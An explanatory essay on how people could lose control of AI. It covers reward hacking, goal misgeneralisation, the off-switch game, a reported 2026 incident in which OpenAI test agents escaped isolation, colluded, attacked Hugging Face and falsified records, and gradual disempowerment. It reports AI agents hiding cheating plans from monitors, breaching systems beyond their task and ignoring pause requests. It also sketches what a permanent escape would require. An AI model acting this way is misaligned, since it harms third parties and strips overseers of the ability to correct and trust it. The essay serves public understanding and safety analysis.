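People lose control when they can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems that matter to them. For that to happen, a system has to pursue something its makers did not intend and be able to keep going when they try to stop it. Training already produces systems that do things nobody wanted, and in 2026 some of them did real damage. There is much less evidence that any of them could resist being stopped by people who knew what it was doing.

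### How training produces the wrong goal

Developers train a modern AI system by giving it tasks and scoring its attempts, rather than by writing goals into it line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the system, called weights, so that it does more of whatever scored well. The weakness of this method, called reinforcement learning, is that the score is only a proxy for what the developers want.

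Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. A well-known example, repeated in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is a program that learned to play a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the developers assumed that a program trained to score points would also learn to win. Instead, it circled in a place where the targets kept reappearing and never finished the race. It scored about 20% more than human players, even though its boat caught fire and crashed into others.

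More capable systems find more elaborate ways to cheat. When OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software, the agent found a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface, got hold of the original and submitted a copy, which earned a high reward. OpenAI found that such complex cheating became more common during one of its training runs in 2026, and that the training then reinforced it.

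Developers can penalise cheating only when they detect it. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its working revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but often no longer wrote down its plan.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that earns full marks in training but is wrong in other situations. It can happen even when the score correctly measures what the designers want. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to run and jump through a game level to reach a coin, which was always at the far right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles well, so the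 problem was the goal it had learned rather than a lack of skill.

The mistake became much rarer when the researchers put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels. That is encouraging, but they already knew to vary the coin's position. Nobody can list every coincidence in the training of a system that does chemistry, law and programming.

OpenAI may have seen a larger case of goal misgeneralisation. Some of its agents were supposed to work alone and had no tools for teamwork, but they found ways to collaborate and later attacked other people's systems. OpenAI believes they collaborated because it trains some of its other agents to work in teams. It doesn't call this goal misgeneralisation, and it could equally be a useful skill that appeared in the wrong place.

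### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence with errors like these would kill everyone. They limit the claim to superintelligence built with something like today's methods and understanding.

They begin with the fact that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Anyone at the company can look at the weights, but nobody can read a goal off them or put a chosen goal in. So the system ends up with one of the many goals that would have fitted its training. Their main analogy, like the contraception example, comes from evolution. A taste for sugar helped people get energy, but people then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. Nobody who studied early humans could have predicted sucralose, and the authors think it would be just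 as hard to predict what a superintelligence would want once it had options it never had in training.

They add that, whatever the system wanted, keeping billions of people alive would almost certainly not be the best way to get it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the same institute, describes two ways people might die. The system might kill them on purpose, for instance to stop them from building a rival, or they might die as a side effect of whatever it did with the planet.

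Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how an AI would take over. They compare this to a beginner playing a strong chess program, who can't predict which moves will beat him but can be confident that he will lose. They add that there would be no second attempt at alignment. Engineers usually learn from failures, but an alignment method that worked on systems too weak to take over would have to work the first time on a system that could.

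Scher and colleagues argue that developers are not on course to manage this because they have not yet solved easier problems. Users can still trick leading models into giving answers that developers tried to prevent, and models still cheat at tasks and lie to users despite developers' best efforts.

Critics have disputed nearly every step of the argument. In a 2025 review, the philosopher William MacAskill objected to the analogy with evolution because AI developers inspect their systems, test them in artificial situations and retrain the ones that worry them, none of which evolution could do. He also said the argument conflates imperfect alignment, where a system sometimes does what nobody intended, with catastrophic misalignment, where it tries to disempower humanity if it gets the chance. This seems the most important criticism. The boat program was imperfectly aligned, and so is every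 chatbot that flatters its users, but neither is much evidence about whether a later system would want to disempower people.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, raises an objection to arguing from the number of goals that would fit the training. It points out that far more networks would memorise their training examples and fail on new ones than would learn the general pattern. If counting alone determined the result, machine learning would hardly ever work. It does work because training favours some solutions over others. This defeats an argument based only on counting, but it doesn't show that training favours the solution the developers had in mind, since "run to the right" is also a general pattern and a simpler one than "get the coin".

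Clara Collier's review for the magazine *Asterisk*, *More Was Possible* (2025), focuses on the book's claim that people get only one attempt. If systems improve gradually, people can learn from the failures of one generation before they build the next. The claim is much stronger if capability jumps, and Collier thought the book did too little to show that it would. The case for faster progress has strengthened since then, because Anthropic's models are already speeding up its research. But in 2026 there were also several public failures by systems that could not take over anything, as one would expect if progress is gradual.

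The book's title implies near-certainty, but a conclusion that depends on several uncertain steps can be much less certain than each step. If an argument has four steps, and each is 80% likely when the ones before it hold, the conclusion is about 41% likely (0.8⁴). Readers can reject the title and still find the argument alarming. Scher and colleagues, who defend the book's thesis, acknowledge that many experts put the chance of extinction closer to 10%.

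### When would a machine leave its off switch alone?

Slightly wrong goals are much less dangerous if people can correct them, but Russell's coffee robot had a reason to stop people from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out what sort of machine would have a reason to let people switch it off.

The game has one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once without asking the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

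Suppose the robot thinks that its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that being off is worth 0. The average results are:

- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Waiting for a well-informed human: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is better because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot gains 4 from the human's knowledge, so it keeps its switch working even without a rule that tells it to.

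The gain depends on the human's decision carrying information. If lightning struck half the time and switched the robot off at random, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to put up a lightning rod. People who make mistakes fall somewhere between the perfect supervisor and the lightning. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

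0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

which drops below 4 when *e* is more than one third. The same calculation with other degrees of confidence gives these results:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Human error rate above which the robot does better to bypass the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
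| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain it is right gains nothing by waiting for a human's decision, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable its off switch. A more capable system could therefore become harder to correct. As it learns, it may grow surer of its own judgement and more aware of how often people are wrong, and both changes give it more reason to act alone. Sometimes acting alone would be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a system with badly mistaken goals and great confidence would also stop competent adults from switching it off.

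Designers can't solve this by making a machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no information about what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty reduces a machine's usefulness more when it has more options to choose from, which is a problem for general systems. They also warned that their result depends on the human's decision being the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics.

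The game's largest assumption is that the robot's goal is already to do what is good for the human. The boat-racing program had learned to collect points, not to work out what people wanted, and a correction that sent it back to the race would have lowered its score. The game shows designers how a machine with good goals might stay correctable, but they still need a way to give it those goals.

### The attack on Hugging Face

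In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. To see what they were capable of, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents escaped that environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data. OpenAI says an unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity.

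Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. During the following week they also gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company says that no customer data or products were affected.

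OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking anyone, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. An internal security alert led OpenAI to discover on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI then let in outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact what they wrote. There was so much material that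 they had AI agents read much of it, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The main facts are still about as well established as one could expect, because OpenAI, the victim and the investigators agree on them.

The motive is less clear. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), security researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer compared the agents to a student who breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key. Wijk and colleagues came to a different view a month later. The agents had worked out the answers days earlier but believed the automatic scorer would reject any answer they had not found in the intended way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI also describes the worry about the scorer but gives more weight to the search for solutions.

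On either account, this was reward hacking on a large scale. The attack could not have improved the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had found their answers.

Most of the agents also had no honest way to succeed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack came from that group. Some were impossible because of mistakes in the test. A sensible person would have reported the fault and stopped, but the agents had rarely learned to give up. OpenAI now rewards models for saying that a task is broken or for stopping safely.

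The agents' written reasoning also shows that a agent willing to defer can defer to the wrong party, a possibility the off-switch game leaves out. One agent noted that it should not harm a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. So the training had given at least some of the agents a working sense of what was out of bounds, though it failed in some cases and not in others.

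Many people objected to the word "rogue". The social scientist Hannes Cools told The Korea Times that switching off safeguards is a human decision, and that talk of a rogue AI draws criticism away from the company. Moody (2026) makes a similar complaint in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*. They are right about who is responsible. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and an account that mentions only the human decisions leaves out the agents' unexpected behavior.

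The missing safeguards make a large difference. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that it gives to ChatGPT users, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The risk in any single conversation would then be much lower, but a company that runs a hundred times as many agents in the safer setting should still expect about as many break-ins in total.

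### Other failures in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests that the company had set up wrongly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic itself established that the breaches dated back to April and that malicious software published by one model had run on 15 systems.

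The UK AI Security Institute also reported unsanctioned behaviour in its own security tests. Moody quotes its account of agents that invented human identities and used them to deceive people. In September, The Next Web's article *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* described a later set of the institute's tests, which took place entirely in simulation with OpenAI's security filters off. An early version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol.

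Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. No outside harm is known. The decision counts in OpenAI's favour, but the failure appeared about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when the company had already made addressing this kind of behaviour a priority.

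There may be other cases that nobody has found. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Some of that information has come from outsiders with no access to the companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. There was no evidence that this probing let the agents break in. OpenAI said it had disclosed the 13 May event, though researchers thought the activity went beyond what the company had described. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them.

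### How far is this from a permanent loss of control?

Most of these failures happened in tests of hacking ability. The testers had asked the models to break into systems, and several of the tests had faulty isolation or reduced safeguards. The failures are therefore poor evidence about how models handle everyday requests, such as planning a holiday, but better evidence about the risk inside AI companies, where a loss of control would most likely begin. These companies use their newest models before anyone else does, and in these cases they used them with weaker protection than their customers get.

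Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low in its Risk Report of August 2026, after disclosing its own breaches. Outsiders have so far checked this rating only lightly, though it may well be right. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had far more access for its November review, but that review covered the risks from automated research.

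METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' attempts to find it and shut it down. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

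The events of July fit this assessment quite well. OpenAI had started the agents itself, but for days it did not know what they were doing, and they achieved a great deal in that time. When OpenAI checked, it stopped the tests, secured the main model's weights and cut off the agents' access. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout and had no plan for surviving without them. They were also disorganised, and some blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

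To escape permanently, a system would need computers that its makers could not find or switch off. It would also need a copy of its weights on those computers, or a way to stop people from deleting the original. It would need a goal that extended beyond a test, whereas the July agents were trying to get a passing mark. And it would have to withstand a response from companies and governments that knew about it and had AI systems of their own. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators concluded that the July agents could do all this.

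Those obstacles protect people only if somebody notices in time, and OpenAI was slow to notice. The alert that exposed the attack came on 19 July, 68 days after the first agent left a message for others on 12 May. A team at OpenAI had seen some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. The delay complicates both sides of the argument over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Collier hopes that people will learn from weaker systems, which requires both warnings and people who understand them. In this case the warnings came, but people did not understand them for about two months.

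OpenAI estimates that the monitoring software it now uses would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, though it made that estimate already knowing what to look for. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Both measures should help a lot against a repeat of the July incident.

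People disagree sharply about how long they will be enough. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. By November the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, calls such short timelines an outlier. Most people in the same circles expect risks that extreme to be a few years away, and many outside them reject the premises.

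One finding from July supports Cotra's worry about future warnings. OpenAI's new monitoring relies heavily on reading what agents write down and checking what they do. The July agents, who thought the scorer would read their records, extensively researched how to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found altered passages in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated, though all the alterations they saw were small.

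## Could people lose control of their future without any AI disobeying?

Suppose every AI system does what its owner asks, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which did things nobody had asked them to do. A manufacturer asks for lower costs, a ministry asks for quicker decisions, and a studio asks for shows that people will keep watching. Each request shifts a little more work from people to machines. After some decades, people could have very little say in what happens to them.

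*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loss of influence could become permanent, and could even end in extinction if people could no longer get enough food, land and energy to survive.

### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people may influence institutions more simply by being needed. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers, so both have to keep many people healthy and willing to cooperate, even if the leaders don't care about them. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

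Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their people largely because they relied on them for labour, taxes and military service. But being needed does not guarantee good treatment, since plantation owners needed enslaved people and treated them terribly. Being needed mostly protects people who can withhold what they provide, for instance by quitting or refusing to fight. The worry about AI is that people who have this bargaining power now would lose it.

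### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. So most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because they earn money by doing so, and she can buy it because somebody pays for her work.

If AI does the work, the money for that work goes to the AI's owners. Employers would have good reasons to switch to AI, since a human expert takes years to train, while a company can run as many copies of a trained system as its computers allow. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and provide safe working conditions for people, but not for software. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to a faster rival. Even the expectation of automation could speed it up, because students won't spend years learning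 a job they expect to disappear, which will leave employers with fewer people to hire.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Disempowerment is relative if, for example, total output grows 20-fold while human spending only doubles. People are then twice as rich, but their share of spending falls from 70% to 7%, and most of the economy no longer depends on what they want. Disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

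Companies might not protect their human customers, because they can sell to each other instead. A chip maker can sell to data centres, and a data centre can sell computing to the chip maker's design department. Such an economy could grow for a long time without selling much to households.

### Culture

Ideas and customs spread when people adopt them and pass them on. This limits how harmful they can be, because a cult that kills its members loses the people who would recruit others. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit would disappear if AI systems wrote most of what people read, decided who saw it and made up much of the audience themselves. An ideology could then spread no matter how much it harmed its human followers.

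Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about them, so the character entered the text that companies use to train later models. Models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it survives partly because models can easily reproduce it.

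People could also lose cultural influence even if their own art flourished. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, where artists make remarkable work with modern tools while their communities remain marginal in the countries around them. Chatbots that serve as friends or partners could shape people's opinions more closely than any broadcaster can.

The cultural part of the argument is the most speculative. People still choose much of what they watch and read, and AI systems are not yet an audience that anyone needs to please.

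### The state

Governments depend on people to carry out orders as well as to pay for them. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official can apply a harsh rule leniently. Automated police and administrators might do neither. AI could also help a government predict protests and stop them before they grow. And if AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might not understand their rights without asking another AI system.

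Taxes show most clearly how a government's incentives could change. Imagine a country that raises $100 billion a year: $70 billion from taxes on labour, $10 billion from five AI firms that pay equal amounts, and $20 billion from everything else. Twenty years later, it still raises $100 billion, but labour now provides $15 billion and the AI firms provide $65 billion. If taxes on labour rise and fall in proportion to earnings, the same events have quite different effects on the budget:

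| Event | Change in yearly revenue at first | Change 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all workers strike for a month | −$2.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Better schooling raises everyone's earnings by 10% | +$7 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| One of the five AI firms moves abroad | −$2 billion | −$13 billion |

If the better schooling costs $4 billion a year, it pays for itself at first but later loses $2.5 billion a year. A finance minister who cared only about the budget would build the schools at first and later close them. By then, the minister would also worry much less about the unions and much more about the five chief executives.

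Elections would still give the government a reason to listen to its citizens, but it would lose less money if it ignored them or made elections less meaningful. Nationalising the AI firms would stop them from leaving, but the government would then need almost nobody's consent to raise money. Citizens would have to rely on their votes, and on police and soldiers who respected the result.

### What oil-rich states suggest

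Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and oil exporters are the usual example. Kulveit and colleagues repeat the standard explanation of how these states become independent of their people. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government uses oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

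The evidence for this is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But many had been autocracies before anyone found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a firmly established democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

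This is moderately good news for today's democracies, since institutions that are already strong seem able to survive a change in who funds them. People can also lose political power without becoming poor. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government, which is closer to relative than absolute disempowerment.

AI could be worse than oil, though, because it might also replace the guards and police that an oil-rich government still needs. AI firms may also be harder to tax than oilfields, because they can move to another country.

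### How one loss speeds up another

People usually expect a loss of influence in one place to be corrected somewhere else. If companies treat workers badly, for example, voters can demand new laws. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies can also influence voters and governments, as tobacco companies did for decades by using their profits to shape public opinion and policy. AI firms could do the same with a much larger share of the economy. Weaker rules would let them automate more, and the profits would pay for more lobbying.

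Repairing one loss can also make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but people now depend on the government for their living just when it no longer needs their taxes. If the government then bans AI propaganda to protect public debate, it gains power over what people may read, including criticism of itself.

A country could decide to keep people in charge and accept slower growth, but less cautious countries might then overtake it economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think such measures need international coordination. They say no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human control.

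### When a few people no longer need the rest

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to want power, but AI could also help people who do. The coup attempted by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that other people use. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI capable of supporting a coup.

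Suppose a plot needs 500 soldiers and officials, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If obedient AI systems replace all but five of them, the chance rises to 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The 1% is invented, and real plotters choose people they trust, but a plot that needs fewer people is still less likely to be exposed.

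No army can yet replace most of its soldiers with machines, so the danger comes mainly from later systems. Better alignment with the user's wishes would not remove the danger, because a usurper wants an AI that reliably obeys its owner. Developers could train systems to refuse illegal orders, much as a few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. This would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide, as long as the usurper doesn't control the training.

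### Is AI already replacing workers?

If AI is making people less necessary, the effect should eventually show in the job market. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for signs of this in American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how well language models can do their tasks. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the top two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the top group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

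Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were mostly in occupations where people mainly have AI do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. That pattern is the best evidence that AI is part of the cause.

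Other results in the same study are reasons for caution. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen about 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth, but allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cut this gap to 9 points. Something other than AI may therefore have hurt young graduates, although AI might also harm graduates in particular because it is good at what universities teach. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll records but 2.2 points in a large national government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

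Working from home is a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. New employees learn more slowly when they rarely sit near experienced colleagues, and managers find it harder to supervise them. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. On its own, high exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

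The timing also favours their explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their own analysis, the gap fell only from 18 points to 15. They suspect the two studies disagree because of differences in their data. Remote work and AI may well both have contributed to the decline, and Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI.

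Unemployment figures show little sign of a crisis. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in recent American graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not classed as unemployed. This doesn't contradict the payroll records, because someone who can't get a programming job may take another kind of job.

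Companies that spend heavily on AI may be hiring more. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which entry-level employment at the biggest investors in AI grew 12% in the two years after they adopted it. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, since firms that are already growing can afford to spend more on AI.

AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, though by how much is still very uncertain. Nothing so far suggests that employers need people much less overall. But this is only weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. At first, AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but eventually too few are left. Since the theory fits both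 rising and falling wages, it needs other tests. Those they suggest include tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

### Why people might keep control anyway

Earlier automation did not disempower most people. About 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, yet the farm workers' descendants found other work and became much richer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to work that machines couldn't do. Advanced AI could learn the new jobs too. If it can do a job for $2 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a person more than that for the same work.

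That reply depends on there being enough AI to meet demand. If chips and electricity are scarce, companies will use AI where it earns most and hire people for the rest, perhaps at good wages. Some customers will also insist on a human nurse or priest. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, expects physical bottlenecks and political opposition to slow full automation, and cites a poll in which 65% of Americans rejected a world without work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Bottlenecks could give people decades to adapt, but most would eventually end.

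People would also keep their property and their votes. If the economy grew 20-fold and share prices rose as much, someone with $10,000 in shares would have $200,000. Kulveit and colleagues respond with Beren Millidge's argument that owners of old wealth can lose power when technology changes quickly, as the English landed aristocracy lost power to the entrepreneurs of the industrial revolution. But many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, so their history is better evidence of relative than of absolute disempowerment. A more serious problem is that many people own no shares and would need governments to redistribute wealth to them.

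Voters have a strong bargaining position while governments still need their work and taxes. They could use it to demand a public stake in AI firms or stronger constitutional protections. The argument that people will gradually lose power is weaker if they act early than if they wait until unemployment is widespread.

Aligned AI could help people act early to keep control of their future. If everyone had an AI adviser as capable as those of governments and large companies, people could understand complicated laws, notice when they were losing influence and organise in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests.

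However, advice doesn't give people bargaining power. A good lawyer can tell a tenant exactly how he will lose his home and still be unable to prevent it. AI delegates would help most if people gave them something to bargain with, such as votes, property or legal rights that other AI systems could not override. The delegates would also have to be loyal to the people they represented, even if the companies that built them wanted something else.

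## Does AI reduce contact between people?

Kulveit and colleagues worry about chatbots that serve as friends or partners mainly because the chatbots could shape people's opinions. A more everyday concern is that someone who keeps her job, her vote and her savings could still end up talking mostly to software.

AI could reduce contact between people in four ways. Time with chatbots can replace time with friends, as when a teenager spends the evening talking to a character on an app. People may turn to AI for advice and comfort. A man who has quarrelled with his brother, for example, might ask ChatGPT what to do instead of ringing his sister. Chatbots that constantly agree with people may weaken habits that friendship needs, such as apologising. And businesses can replace receptionists and tutors with software, which removes contact even for customers who never wanted a chatbot.

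AI might also have the opposite effect. It could comfort people who have nobody to talk to, or let shy people rehearse difficult conversations.

Contact seems to matter for health as well as happiness. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites an analysis of 70 studies in which isolation, loneliness and living alone each predicted a 26% to 32% higher likelihood of early death. Illness may explain some of that link, since it can isolate people.

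Americans were seeing less of their friends long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. According to the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on loneliness, time spent with friends in person fell from about 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, partly because of the pandemic. A further decline since ChatGPT's release would be weak evidence against AI without evidence that AI contributed to it.

### How many people use AI for company?

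An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some, such as Replika and Character.AI, are built for this purpose, but people also use general chatbots this way. Estimates of the share of people who do this range from one in 25 to nearly three in four, mostly because the surveys cover different groups and measure different things.

For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 American adults in March which of a list of activities they had used AI tools for. Companionship was the least common, at 5%, and 15% had used AI for personal advice. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,119 adults a similar question in February, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported similar answers.

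A British survey got a much higher figure by asking about several uses in one question. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that a third of 2,028 adults had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and another 4% daily. Most of these users used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, and few used an app designed for companionship.

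The highest figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Michael Robb and Supreet Mann's survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 for the charity Common Sense Media. The survey described AI companions as digital friends or characters that people can text or talk with whenever they want, and 72% of the teenagers had used one at least once. About half used them at least a few times a month, which is a better measure of habit. In Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of teenagers said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

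| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Ever using chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Quinnipiac University | US adults | Having used AI tools for companionship | 5% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew | US teenagers | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
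| Quinnipiac University | US adults | Having used AI tools for personal advice | 15% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Robb and Mann | US teenagers | Ever using an AI companion | 72% |

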